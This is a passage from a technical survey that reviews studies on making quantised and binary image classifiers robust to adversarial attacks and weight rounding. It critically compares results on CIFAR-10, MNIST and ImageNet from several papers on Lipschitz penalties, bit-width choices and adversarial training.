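After adversarial training, the method improved every transfer result on CIFAR-10. However, accuracies of 83% to 92% at 8/255 suggest that the VGG-16 used to generate the perturbations was trained without adversarial examples. Adversarially trained networks easily resist perturbations from such a network, as they did in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

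### How strong the tests were

The PGD attack moved each pixel by 1/255 per step, taking 2 steps for a budget of 2/255, 10 for 8/255 and 20 for 16/255. Ten steps can carry a pixel from its original value to the edge of an 8/255 budget, but not from one edge to the other, so a pixel whose random start is too far from the best position may never reach it. Lengthening PGD from 7 to 20 steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about 4 points, a drop equal to most of the gain that Lin and colleagues report with adversarial training.

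Using a short attack is more worrying with 1-bit activations, because the straight-through gradient poorly approximates a function that jumps from 0 to 6 at a single point. The 1-bit network that Bernhard and colleagues tested resisted a PGD-like attack far better than it resisted SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients. Lin and colleagues used no gradient-free attack. Their white-box PGD did reduce the ordinarily trained network to 4%, so the surrogate gradient was clearly useful there, but the attack may still have missed adversarial examples in the adversarially trained networks.

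The experiments also do not show how much the method would save on real hardware. Lin and colleagues describe how they round activations but do not state the precision of the weights. They focus on activations because an attack changes the input. If the weights stayed at full precision, a chip could not use its fast integer arithmetic, which multiplies rounded weights by rounded activations. Costa and Pinto similarly complain that the paper does not make its scope clear, since the rounding scheme and network size differ greatly between a graphics processor and a microcontroller.

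Both datasets consist of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, so the robustness results say nothing directly about larger images or more classes.

### Later tests

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) came closest to an independent replication in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, where they re-ran the penalty as a baseline for their own method. They measured clean accuracy after post-training quantisation and did not attack the networks. They also state that they rounded both weights and activations, unlike the original experiments, which supports the view that Lin and colleagues rounded only activations.

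| Network and dataset | Bits for weights / activations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 8 / 4 | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 4 / 4 | 11.5% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 / 4 | 85.5% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 / 4 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
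| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Full precision | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 6 / 6 | 63.8% | 62.3% |

The penalty made the VGG-like network more robust to rounding but made ResNet-18 slightly worse at every precision. It also lowered full-precision accuracy by a point or more in all three cases, whereas the original experiments showed a small rise. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the strictness of the penalty. It pushes every singular value towards 1, including those already small, and it grows with the fourth power of the large ones, which probably hinders training.

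Their results suggest that the improvement in clean accuracy depends on the architecture or the training recipe. They don't refute the original results, because a network can adapt to rounding only if the rounding is applied during training.

Two later papers mention the method or its results without repeating the experiment. *Defending with Errors* (2022) cites the 2019 paper for a baseline called "DQ", but describes a 4-bit network trained with a different rounding method and mentions no penalty. Attacks transferred to that baseline in 60% to 74% of cases, a result that applies to plain quantisation. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) compares its defence with the best published figure from earlier work on robust quantised networks, apparently the 2019 paper, without retraining the older method.

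There seems to be no published evaluation of Defensive Quantization under AutoAttack, which appeared a year after it, in 2020. A related result suggests that the method's reported gain of 6 points might shrink under that attack. *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that combining PGD training with an orthogonal final layer improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.1 points at 8/255. The comparison is rough, because that method constrains only one layer and involves no rounding.

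Research on orthogonality has moved from penalties to layers that are orthogonal by construction. *LipSSD* (2026) uses such convolutions in an object detector because constraining the full convolution matrix directly would take too much computation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) evaluates its networks by provable accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of a particular attack.

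Even AutoAttack might not be sufficient to test Defensive Quantization. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled version of PGD reduced the accuracy of binary networks to 0% in every case. Two of AutoAttack's components, Square Attack and PGD with a loss based on score ratios, were weaker, and Square Attack never reduced accuracy to 0%.

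## Lipschitz control for rounded weights and binary networks

Defensive Quantization rounds activations, but a device saves memory mainly by storing rounded weights. Rounding a layer's weights replaces its matrix W with W + ΔW, where each entry of ΔW is the rounding error of one weight. ΔW is the same for every image, and its effect on the layer has a simple bound.

### How far a weight error can travel

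A layer that receives the input x produces Wx before rounding and Wx + ΔWx afterwards, so its output moves by ΔWx, and

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖x‖

The norm ‖ΔW‖₂ depends on the pattern of the individual rounding errors. In a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a step size of 0.01, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. If the errors behave like independent random numbers in that range, the norm is about 0.13. If they all had the same sign and the maximum size, it would be 2.56.

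At very low precision, the errors no longer behave like small random noise. A symmetric 3-bit quantiser with range −c to c rounds every weight with magnitude below c/6 to zero. If one weight is much larger than the rest, most of the others become zero and ΔW is almost as large as W.

The proof in *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) extends the bound to a whole network by rounding one layer at a time, starting with the first. Each new version differs from the previous one in a single layer, and the difference then passes through later layers that still have their original weights. For linear layers with ReLUs between them, adding up these differences gives

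‖f_rounded(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖₂ · ‖xₗ‖ · ‖Wₗ₊₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂

where xₗ is the input to layer l once all the layers before it have rounded weights. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) has a similar lemma for the ℓ∞ norm. With ten layers of spectral norm 1.5, an error in the first layer can grow about 38 times on its way to the output. If every norm is 1, the errors only add up.

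The bound does not account for errors that cancel. Suppose two layers have a single weight of 1 each, and rounding changes these to 1.1 and 0.9. Their product is 0.99, close to the original 1. Quantization Error Propagation (QEP) adjusts each layer before rounding to compensate for errors in earlier layers. Here it would lower the second weight to 0.909, and the same rounding error of −0.1 would then make the product 0.89. QEP's published guarantee, which rests on a Lipschitz bound, is stated for any fixed set of rounding errors, but *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) shows that it fails for two layers of this kind.

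### Adversarially trained networks lose more

When an attack adds δ to the input of a layer with rounded weights, the output changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ + ΔWx + ΔWδ

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, call the first term the adversarial loss and the second the quantisation loss. They drop the third because it is usually much smaller, but it is the only term in which rounding changes the effect of the attack. The quantisation loss measures how much rounding disturbs the network on any image, attacked or not.

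They use ‖ΔW‖₂ to find the layers that rounding disturbs most, and treat a value above 1 as a sign of amplification. This threshold is arbitrary because the effect of an error depends on the layer's own norm. An error of norm 1 is minor in a layer of norm 6, but it is twice the norm of a layer of norm 0.5.

They trained a four-layer network on MNIST and a 32-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, then rounded the weights to 3 bits without retraining and kept activations at full precision. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, they tried feedback learning, an earlier method of Song's that retrains a network on generated examples to move its class boundaries away from the data.

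| Dataset | Training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3 bits | White-box PGD, full precision | White-box PGD, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.4% | 42.7% | 97.8% | 33.8% |
| MNIST | Feedback learning | 99.2% | 99.0% | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |
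| CIFAR-10 | Feedback learning | 93.8% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Rounding reduced clean accuracy on MNIST by 56 points for the adversarially trained network and 0.2 points for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the reductions were 67 and 47 points, respectively. The values of ‖ΔW‖₂ are partly consistent with these results. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had the largest ‖ΔW‖₂. On CIFAR-10, its last layer had a norm above 2, larger than in the other two networks, but the errors in its earlier layers were small.

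Song and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reshapes the class boundaries without making them tolerant of shifts in the weights. The problem may occur only at very low precision, since Costa and Pinto found that their small embedded networks kept the benefits of adversarial training and similar defences after rounding.

The 2020 paper also proposes a defence that its authors openly describe as gradient masking. After training, they pass the weights of the last layers through a curve that audio engineers use to compress signals:

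F(w) = sign(w) · ln(1 + 255|w|) / ln 256

This turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23, so it probably enlarges the class scores enough to saturate the softmax. On CIFAR-10, the 3-bit network with feedback learning and this mapping scored 86.9% under white-box PGD but 23.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which bypasses the softmax. The paper's main reported gain on CIFAR-10, 27.84 points over the next best method, is an average that includes the attacks with masked gradients.

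### Choosing the precision layer by layer

A year later, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, used the same norm to choose a precision for each layer of an adversarially trained network. Their algorithm starts each layer at 1 bit and adds bits until two conditions hold:

- The norm of the rounded matrix is at most 110% of the original norm.
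- The norm of ΔW is at most 0.3, or at most 1.5 if the original norm is 3 or more.

It does this once with evenly spaced levels and once with logarithmic levels, which lie closer together near zero, and keeps whichever gives the smaller ‖ΔW‖₂. Song and colleagues found the thresholds by trial and do not justify them. The conditions also leave out two factors in the bound, the length of the layer's input and the amplification by later layers.

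| Weights of the adversarially trained network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, white-box PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.4% | 94.4% | 87.3% | 46.8% |
| 3 bits, evenly spaced | 42.7% | 40.2% | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic | 93.5% | 81.6% | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| Chosen layer by layer | 94.3% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 48.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the algorithm raised accuracy from 33.9% to 81.8%, recovering most of the loss, without using more bits on average. It chose logarithmic levels everywhere, with 4 bits in the first two layers and the last, 2 bits in nine layers and 3 bits in the other twenty. Cutting nine layers to 2 bits is unlikely to have helped, so the gain seems to come from one extra bit in each of three layers. Engineers often keep the first and last layers at higher precision anyway. The paper doesn't test a network with 4 bits in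 those layers and 3 bits elsewhere, which would have shown whether the norms were needed to find this setting.

The measured norms poorly predict the accuracy gains. On MNIST, the average ‖ΔW‖₂ over the layers whose settings changed fell from 1.83 to 0.91, while clean accuracy rose by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, the average stayed at 0.26 while accuracy rose by 48 points. The standard deviation did fall, from 0.39 to 0.13, as it would if a single layer had a very large error before the change. The worst layer may therefore matter far more than the average.

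Song and colleagues conclude that their method restores robustness to the full-precision level, which holds for white-box PGD on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where the network remained 12 points worse. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker knew only the network's structure, PGD accuracy fell from 80.6% to 75.7%. Song and colleagues label their FGSM attacks "weak" and "strong" without giving perturbation budgets, so their figures are hard to compare with results at 8/255.

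### Penalising the gradient with respect to the weights

Alizadeh and colleagues trained networks to tolerate rounding without fixing the precision in advance. A phone could then store one set of weights and round them more coarsely when its battery runs low.

Suppose rounding adds an error eᵢ to each weight wᵢ, and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For small errors,

L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ eᵢgᵢ

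Each error is at most half a step, so the sum is largest when every eᵢ has size Δ/2 and the same sign as gᵢ. The worst-case increase is then (Δ/2) · ‖∇_w L‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This is the FGSM calculation with weights in place of pixels. Alizadeh and colleagues add the ℓ1 norm of the gradient to the training loss, with a matching term for the activations. The same penalty can be used at every precision because the step size only multiplies the norm.

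They argue against using the gradient's Euclidean norm, because the ℓ1 norm can be up to √n times as large for n weights. With 10 million weights, that factor is about 3,200, so a gradient with a small Euclidean norm can have a very large ℓ1 norm. The table gives clean accuracy after rounding both weights and activations.

| Training | VGG-like, CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ResNet-18, ImageNet, 6 bits |
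|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.5% | 84.0% | 63.8% |
| Euclidean gradient penalty | 63.9% | 83.8% | 64.5% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 86.0% | 87.6% | 66.4% |
| Quantisation-aware fine-tuning at this precision | 89.8% | 90.0% | 69.6% |

Fine-tuning for a known precision worked best, but the benefit did not always carry over to other precisions. The VGG-like network fine-tuned for 8-bit weights scored only 32.8% with 4-bit weights. With the ℓ1 penalty, 4-bit accuracy on ImageNet was only 0.2%. A stronger penalty raised it to 55.3% but lowered full-precision accuracy from 70.1% to 64.0%.

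The penalty requires second derivatives, which increased the time for one pass through ImageNet from 33 minutes to 4 hours 45 minutes. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore applied it only for the last 15 passes or during a short fine-tuning phase.

### Tolerating rounding and resisting attacks

If the signs of the rounding errors are unrelated to the gradient, most of the terms eᵢgᵢ cancel, and the typical change in the loss is about (Δ/√12) times the gradient's Euclidean norm. With 10 million weights whose derivatives have similar sizes, the worst case is more than 5,000 times larger. An adversary chooses a harmful perturbation for each image, whereas rounding errors are not chosen to do harm and are the same for every image.

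The two kinds of error also enter the network in different places. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) distinguishes a Lipschitz constant for changes to the weights at a fixed input from the more familiar one for changes to the input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) notes a close theoretical link between them. The link is easy to see in a single linear layer with weights W and input x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient is gxᵀ with respect to the weights and Wᵀg with respect to the input, so making g smaller reduces both.

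However, the penalty can change while adversarial robustness stays the same. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and offsets and halving the next layer's weights doesn't change any output, so the adversarial examples stay the same too. But it does change the gradients with respect to the weights, and therefore the penalty.

The 2020 results show that a network can tolerate rounding without being robust to adversarial attack, and the reverse. Feedback learning produced a CIFAR-10 network that kept 90.1% accuracy with 3-bit weights but scored 5.9% under PGD. An adversarially trained MNIST network scored 97.8% under PGD but 42.7% on clean images after rounding. Alizadeh and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results are evidence only about rounding.

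### Matching norms in binary networks

Restricting weights to −1 and +1 sets a lower bound on the spectral norm of the weight matrix. For a 512 × 512 matrix, the norm lies between about 23 and 512, so a binary layer needs a scaling factor or batch normalisation to keep its output in a reasonable range.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network*, report that spectral normalisation failed when they tried it on binary networks. They attribute this to the "extreme sparsity" of binary weight matrices, which they say makes the calculation of singular values collapse. That explanation cannot be right as stated, because a matrix of −1s and +1s contains no zeros and has singular values like any other matrix.

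A likelier reason is that binarisation discards scale. The binary weights are the signs of full-precision weights kept during training, and dividing the full-precision weights by a positive number does not change the signs. Dividing the binary matrix changes the layer's output, but batch normalisation then cancels the change. Shang and colleagues make a fairer point when they mention the complication of having both full-precision and binary weights in each training step.

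Their alternative estimates the norm from activations. Let A hold a layer's inputs for a batch of N images, one column per image, so that the outputs are WA. The retention matrix is

R = MᵀM, with M = Aᵀ(WA)

If AAᵀ is the identity, R simplifies to AᵀWᵀWA, and its largest eigenvalue equals that of WᵀW, which is the square of W's spectral norm. R is N × N regardless of layer size, and the same construction works for a whole residual block. Shang and colleagues estimate R's largest eigenvalue with five rounds of power iteration, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that this method does not give a safe upper bound.

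The training loss then compares the binary value with a full-precision one at each layer:

L = L_CE + (λ/2) · Σₖ [ (‖R_binary,k‖ / ‖R_full,k‖ − 1) · β^(k−L) ]²

In the exponent, L is the number of layers. The constant β is greater than 1, so later layers count for more. The loss is smallest when the two norms are equal, so it pulls the binary norm towards the full-precision norm even if the full-precision norm is large. In the printed algorithm, the "full-precision" activations are those the binary weights produce just before the sign function. The loss would then compare one network before and after it rounds its activations, not binary weights with full-precision weights.

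The method assumes that the activations of different images are nearly orthogonal. Shang and colleagues support this with correlation maps in which each image's activations correlate only with themselves. The maps are evidence that AᵀA is close to diagonal, but the derivation requires AAᵀ to be the identity. The two conditions are equivalent only if there are as many images as inputs to the layer and every column of A has length 1.

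With fewer images, R covers only the directions present in the batch. Suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. A batch containing only the input (0, 1) gives an estimate of 1, although the true norm is 3. The batches in these experiments contained 128 or 256 images, while a convolutional layer can have many thousands of inputs.

Even exact norms would not bound the change in a binary network's output, because the sign function, like any quantiser, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Shang and colleagues assign it one because training replaces its derivative with that of a smoother function, but the forward pass still uses the sign function itself.

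The method improves accuracy modestly. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a binary ResNet-18 from 58.1% to 59.6% and of ReActNet, a stronger binary network, from 69.4% to 69.8%. It made training about 20% longer but added no overhead at inference.

The robustness test used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and compression. At the highest severity, the penalty lowered the mean corruption error from 89.2% to 84.9% for the same type of ResNet-18. Shang and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, which, unlike these corruptions, are designed to fool the network.

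Resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. In the 2020 MNIST experiments by Song and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 97.2% under Gaussian noise and 4.4% under PGD, while the adversarially trained one scored 77.2% and 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did better under both noise and PGD.

### A Jacobian penalty that nobody added

*Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023) trained a network with ternary weights for microcontrollers. Training rounds a random share of the weights at each step, favouring those with small rounding errors, and increases that share until it can cover the whole network. The trained network occupies 410 KB, compared with about 4.5 MB at full precision.

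Ayaz and colleagues attribute their quantised network's robustness to Jacobian regularisation, which normally means adding the squared Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian to the loss. Their loss has no such term. They argue that QKeras, the quantisation-aware training software they used, introduces the penalty implicitly because backpropagation computes each layer's Jacobian. But backpropagation uses these derivatives to update the weights without penalising their size, and it does so in every network it trains, including the full-precision one that they describe as unprotected.

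On CIFAR-10, the ternary network scored 80.6% on clean images and 80.8% under both FGSM and PGD, so the attacks had no visible effect on accuracy. Their budget was 0.6 in the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes to an image. Spread evenly over 1,024 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1, this budget changes each pixel by about 0.15 of a brightness level on the usual 0–255 scale. The attacks were also run on only 100 images.

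The result under Square Attack is even less believable. The attack's budget was 0.6 in the ℓ∞ norm, enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy under a worst-case attack of that size on ten equally common classes, yet the network scored 73.6%. The attack must have missed nearly all the adversarial examples available to it.

Two years later, largely the same team repeated the evaluation on full test sets in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues, 2025). They kept the argument about an implicit penalty but used much larger attack budgets than before: 0.3 for FGSM and 32/255 for seven-step PGD. The ternary network did better than the standard small network on spoken commands, and on house numbers under three of the six attacks. On CIFAR-10, an undefended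 ResNet was generally more accurate than the ternary network, on clean images and under attack.

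## Adversarial training of quantised networks

To make a quantised network robust, an engineer can use adversarial examples when training the network before rounding, when training it with simulated rounding, or at both stages. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared these options on a single network in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that earlier studies disagreed about quantisation because they differed in whether, and at what stage, they used adversarial training.

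### The order of training and rounding

Li and colleagues used ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They rounded both weights and activations, each to 2, 4, 6 or 8 bits. For post-training quantisation, they used a method that splits the range of values into segments, with finer steps where most values lie. For quantisation-aware training, they used one that learns where to clip the activations.

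Quantisation-aware training ran for 200 epochs from random weights, and for 60 epochs from either an ordinarily trained network or an adversarially trained one (called "robust" below). The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Next step | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rounding only | 92.2% / 0.0% | 87.9% / 0.0% |
| Robust | Rounding only | 77.1% / 46.4% | 76.2% / 47.8% |
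| Random | Ordinary training | 91.7% / 0.0% | 91.2% / 0.0% |
| Robust | Ordinary training | 90.9% / 0.0% | 89.0% / 0.1% |
| Random | Adversarial training | 76.3% / 46.8% | 72.2% / 45.8% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial training | 70.7% / 41.3% | 65.0% / 50.3% |
| Robust | Adversarial training | 77.5% / 46.3% | 76.2% / 48.5% |

Without adversarial training, rounding gave no protection at this budget. Rounding a robust network to 4 bits lowered its clean accuracy by less than a point and did not lower its robust accuracy.

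Fine-tuning the robust network on clean images removed almost all of its robustness. Quantisation-aware fine-tuning is a standard way to recover accuracy after rounding, and here it raised clean accuracy by 12 points, so an engineer who checked only clean accuracy would mistake the result for an improvement. The same fine-tuning without rounding also reduced robust accuracy to zero, so the clean training data caused the loss.

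Adversarial fine-tuning preserved the network's robustness but added little to it. At 4 bits, 60 further epochs of adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 47.8% with rounding alone to 48.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at 76.2%.

The comparison between starting weights is harder to interpret because the amount of adversarial training also differs. Networks that started from robust weights had already been adversarially trained once, whereas those that started from ordinary weights had only 60 epochs of it. That may be why ordinary weights were a worse starting point than random ones, even at full precision.

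*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) gives more support to starting from an ordinary network. It reports that compressing a network and then fine-tuning it on adversarial examples can make it about as robust as an adversarially trained one. Research on pruning, which compresses a network by deleting weights, supports starting from a large robust network. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Ye and colleagues found in 2019 that networks pruned during adversarial training can keep accuracy and robustness that a network of similar size loses when adversarially trained from scratch.

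At 2 bits, every adversarial run failed to converge. Only ordinary training from random weights worked, with 87.0% clean and 0.01% robust accuracy. Coarse activations alone need not prevent adversarial training, since Pavlitska and colleagues report that Rakin and colleagues used it in 2018 on a larger network, a ResNet-18, with activations of 1 to 3 bits. Rounding the weights to 2 bits as well may have made training fail here.

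### The effect of bit-width

Li and colleagues summarise how robust accuracy changes with precision in each setting, but several of these summaries do not match their results. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Setting | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision | Their summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust weights, rounding only | 47.8% | 47.7% | 46.6% | 46.4% | Fewer bits, less robust |
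| Robust weights, adversarial training | 48.5% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 46.3% | Moderate precision is best |
| Random weights, adversarial training | 45.8% | 46.5% | 46.8% | 46.8% | Fewer bits, less robust |
| Ordinary weights, adversarial training | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.9% | 41.3% | Fewer bits, more robust |

In the first setting, robust accuracy rises as precision falls, contradicting its summary. In the second, the lowest precision is best, which also doesn't match its summary. The third setting's results do match its summary.

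The fourth summary depends entirely on the 4-bit network. Its robust accuracy of 50.3% is the highest in the study, 13 points above the 6-bit network's, although its clean accuracy is the lowest. The attack left about 77% of its correct classifications unchanged, compared with 55% at 6 bits. Such a jump between neighbouring precisions could come from gradient masking, an unusual training run or a misprint. A transfer attack would help to distinguish these explanations.

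The other differences are only one or two points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about half a point, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Rounding may also make PGD slightly less effective. To check this, Li and colleagues could have attacked the unrounded robust network and tested the rounded one on the resulting images. An accuracy below 47.8% would have meant that the direct attack was too weak. The robust accuracies in these tables come from PGD. Li and colleagues name AutoAttack as their black-box test, although most of its components use gradients.

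Bit-width had a much larger effect under very weak attacks. With a budget of 1/255 and no adversarial training, rounding activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 33 points, while rounding only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7. Activation rounding may have erased the small perturbations. Lin and colleagues' finding that rounding reduced distances inside a network only at small budgets is consistent with this. Gradient masking could also explain the result, since Bernhard and colleagues found it in networks with coarse activations but not in those with only coarse weights. The benefit had disappeared at 8/255.

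### Copying robustness from a full-precision network

Li and colleagues also trained a quantised student network to imitate a robust full-precision teacher, which had 77.1% clean and 46.4% robust accuracy. This method takes less computation because the student never trains on adversarial examples, so none have to be generated for it.

| Student's starting weights | 3 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | Full precision |
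|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9% / 29.9% | 74.2% / 34.6% | 74.6% / 35.7% | 72.2% / 40.7% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% / 17.0% | 70.0% / 19.4% | 69.9% / 18.7% | 71.6% / 31.6% |
| Robust | Did not converge | 74.4% / 45.1% | 76.4% / 48.5% | 76.7% / 47.9% |

Students that had to learn robustness from the teacher became much less robust when quantised. Rounding to 4 bits lowered robustness by 6 points in students that started from random weights and by 12 points in those that started from ordinary weights.

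Students that started from robust weights did better, but they had little to learn. Li and colleagues point out that the 6-bit student was 2.1 points more robust than its teacher, but the full-precision student was already 1.4 points more robust, so rounding accounts for at most 0.7 points of the gain. At 4 bits, training a student to imitate the teacher gave a worse network than rounding the teacher directly, which kept 76.2% clean and 47.8% robust accuracy.

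Trained on 1% of the training set (500 images), the 6-bit student initialised from robust weights reached 76.5% clean and 47.9% robust accuracy. Rounding the robust network to 6 bits without further training gave 77.0% and 47.7%, so most of this robustness was present before the student was trained.

### Why some robust networks fail after rounding

These results seem to contradict those of Song and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network fell from 87.3% to 19.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they rounded its weights to 3 bits. The two studies even disagree about which kind of network is more fragile:

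| Study and rounding | Clean accuracy lost, ordinary network | Clean accuracy lost, robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 3-bit weights | 47 points | 67 points |
| Li and colleagues, 4-bit weights and activations | 4 points | 1 point |

The studies differ in precision, rounding method and architecture, and no published experiment varies these one at a time. The available evidence points mainly to precision and rounding method.

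Going from 4 bits to 3 can round many more weights to zero. On a symmetric range from −c to c, a 4-bit quantiser rounds weights with magnitude below c/14 to zero, and a 3-bit quantiser rounds those below c/6. If a layer's weights are normally distributed around zero and c is set to the largest magnitude, at ten standard deviations, a 4-bit quantiser would round about half of the weights to zero and a 3-bit quantiser about 90%.

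The imitation experiment also suggests a threshold between 3 and 4 bits for robust starting weights. The student with these weights performed well at 4 bits but did not converge at 3, while students with random and ordinary starting weights could still be trained at 3 bits. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' claim that robust weights work poorly under very coarse rounding.

The placement of the quantisation levels matters too. Song and colleagues recovered some of the accuracy lost at 3 bits just by switching to logarithmic levels. In a preliminary test, they also gave selected layers extra bits, which restored clean accuracy to 83.7%. Li and colleagues used a segmented quantiser that likewise places its finest steps where most weights lie, which would protect a network against a few very large weights.

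Architecture could still explain part of the difference. Song and colleagues used a much wider and deeper network, and Alizadeh and colleagues showed that the same 4-bit rounding can ruin one ordinarily trained network and leave another mostly intact. Rounding the wide network with the segmented method at both 3 and 4 bits would distinguish between these explanations.

Song and colleagues also report that adding quantisation-aware training to adversarial training made the results worse than adversarial training alone. They think the two methods have conflicting goals, but they do not report the numbers. At 4 bits and above, quantisation-aware adversarial training converged and preserved robustness, which does not support a general conflict. If Song and colleagues ran this test at 3 bits, as they did their other 2020 experiments, they may have been close to the point where training breaks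 down.

Training a network to withstand changes in its weights can help it tolerate rounding them to as few as 2 bits. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) reports that 2-bit rounding reduced accuracy by 85 points in an ordinary network and by 29 points in one trained with a loss that accounts for weight changes. Ordinary adversarial training changes only the images, so there is no direct reason to expect it to produce this tolerance.

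### Adding a Lipschitz penalty at full precision

The experiments on Defensive Quantization did not establish how much a Lipschitz penalty adds to adversarial training when there is no rounding. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) come closest to an answer in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, although they used a different penalty.

Their penalty acts on the convolution itself and not on its reshaped weights. For a kernel k with one input and one output channel, they define

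f(ω₁, ω₂) = Σ k(h₁, h₂) · e^(i(h₁ω₁ + h₂ω₂))

where the sum runs over the positions in the kernel. The largest value of |f| is an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm, and the bound gets tighter as images get larger. For the 3 × 3 blur kernel with all weights equal to 1/3, f(0, 0) is 3, so this method detects the threefold amplification that the Parseval penalty misses.

Araujo and colleagues estimate the maximum for a 3 × 3 kernel by evaluating f on a grid of 100 points. The true maximum can be up to 1.25 times the largest value on the grid. In their tests on trained kernels, the estimate averaged 98% to 99% of the true norm and took about an eighth as long as ten rounds of power iteration. An estimate slightly below the true norm is accurate enough for a penalty but not for a guarantee.

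For several channels, the bound becomes

LipBound = √( Σᵢ max over (ω₁, ω₂) of Σⱼ |fᵢⱼ(ω₁, ω₂)|² )

where i runs over output channels and j over input channels. This can be far too large. A layer that copies 640 channels unchanged has a norm of 1, but the formula gives √640, or about 25. For a 1 × 1 convolution, the formula is simply the Frobenius norm of the weights, so the penalty then acts much like weight decay.

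Training minimises the loss on PGD examples, plus weight decay, plus

λ · Σₗ log LipBound(Wₗ)

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the penalty lowers the product bound for the whole network. Unlike an orthogonality penalty, it doesn't pull small singular values up towards 1. It also includes the amplification from batch normalisation, which the Parseval penalty leaves uncontrolled, but it omits the final layer.

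Araujo and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They then attacked the networks with 200-step PGD with ten restarts, and with a Carlini-Wagner attack limited to a Euclidean budget of 0.6 or 0.8.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.6 | Carlini-Wagner, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.4% | 42.6% | 47.7% | 33.4% |
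| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + penalty by power iteration | 78.8% | 43.4% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + LipBound penalty | 80.8% | 45.7% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 59.1% | 19.9% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial + LipBound penalty | 55.2% | 21.5% | 29.4% | 22.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the LipBound penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The gain was three times as large under the stronger Euclidean attack, as one would expect from a penalty on spectral norms. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 51.9% on clean images, from 11.8% to 12.3% under PGD at 8/255, and from 16.8% to 20.4% with a Euclidean budget of 2.

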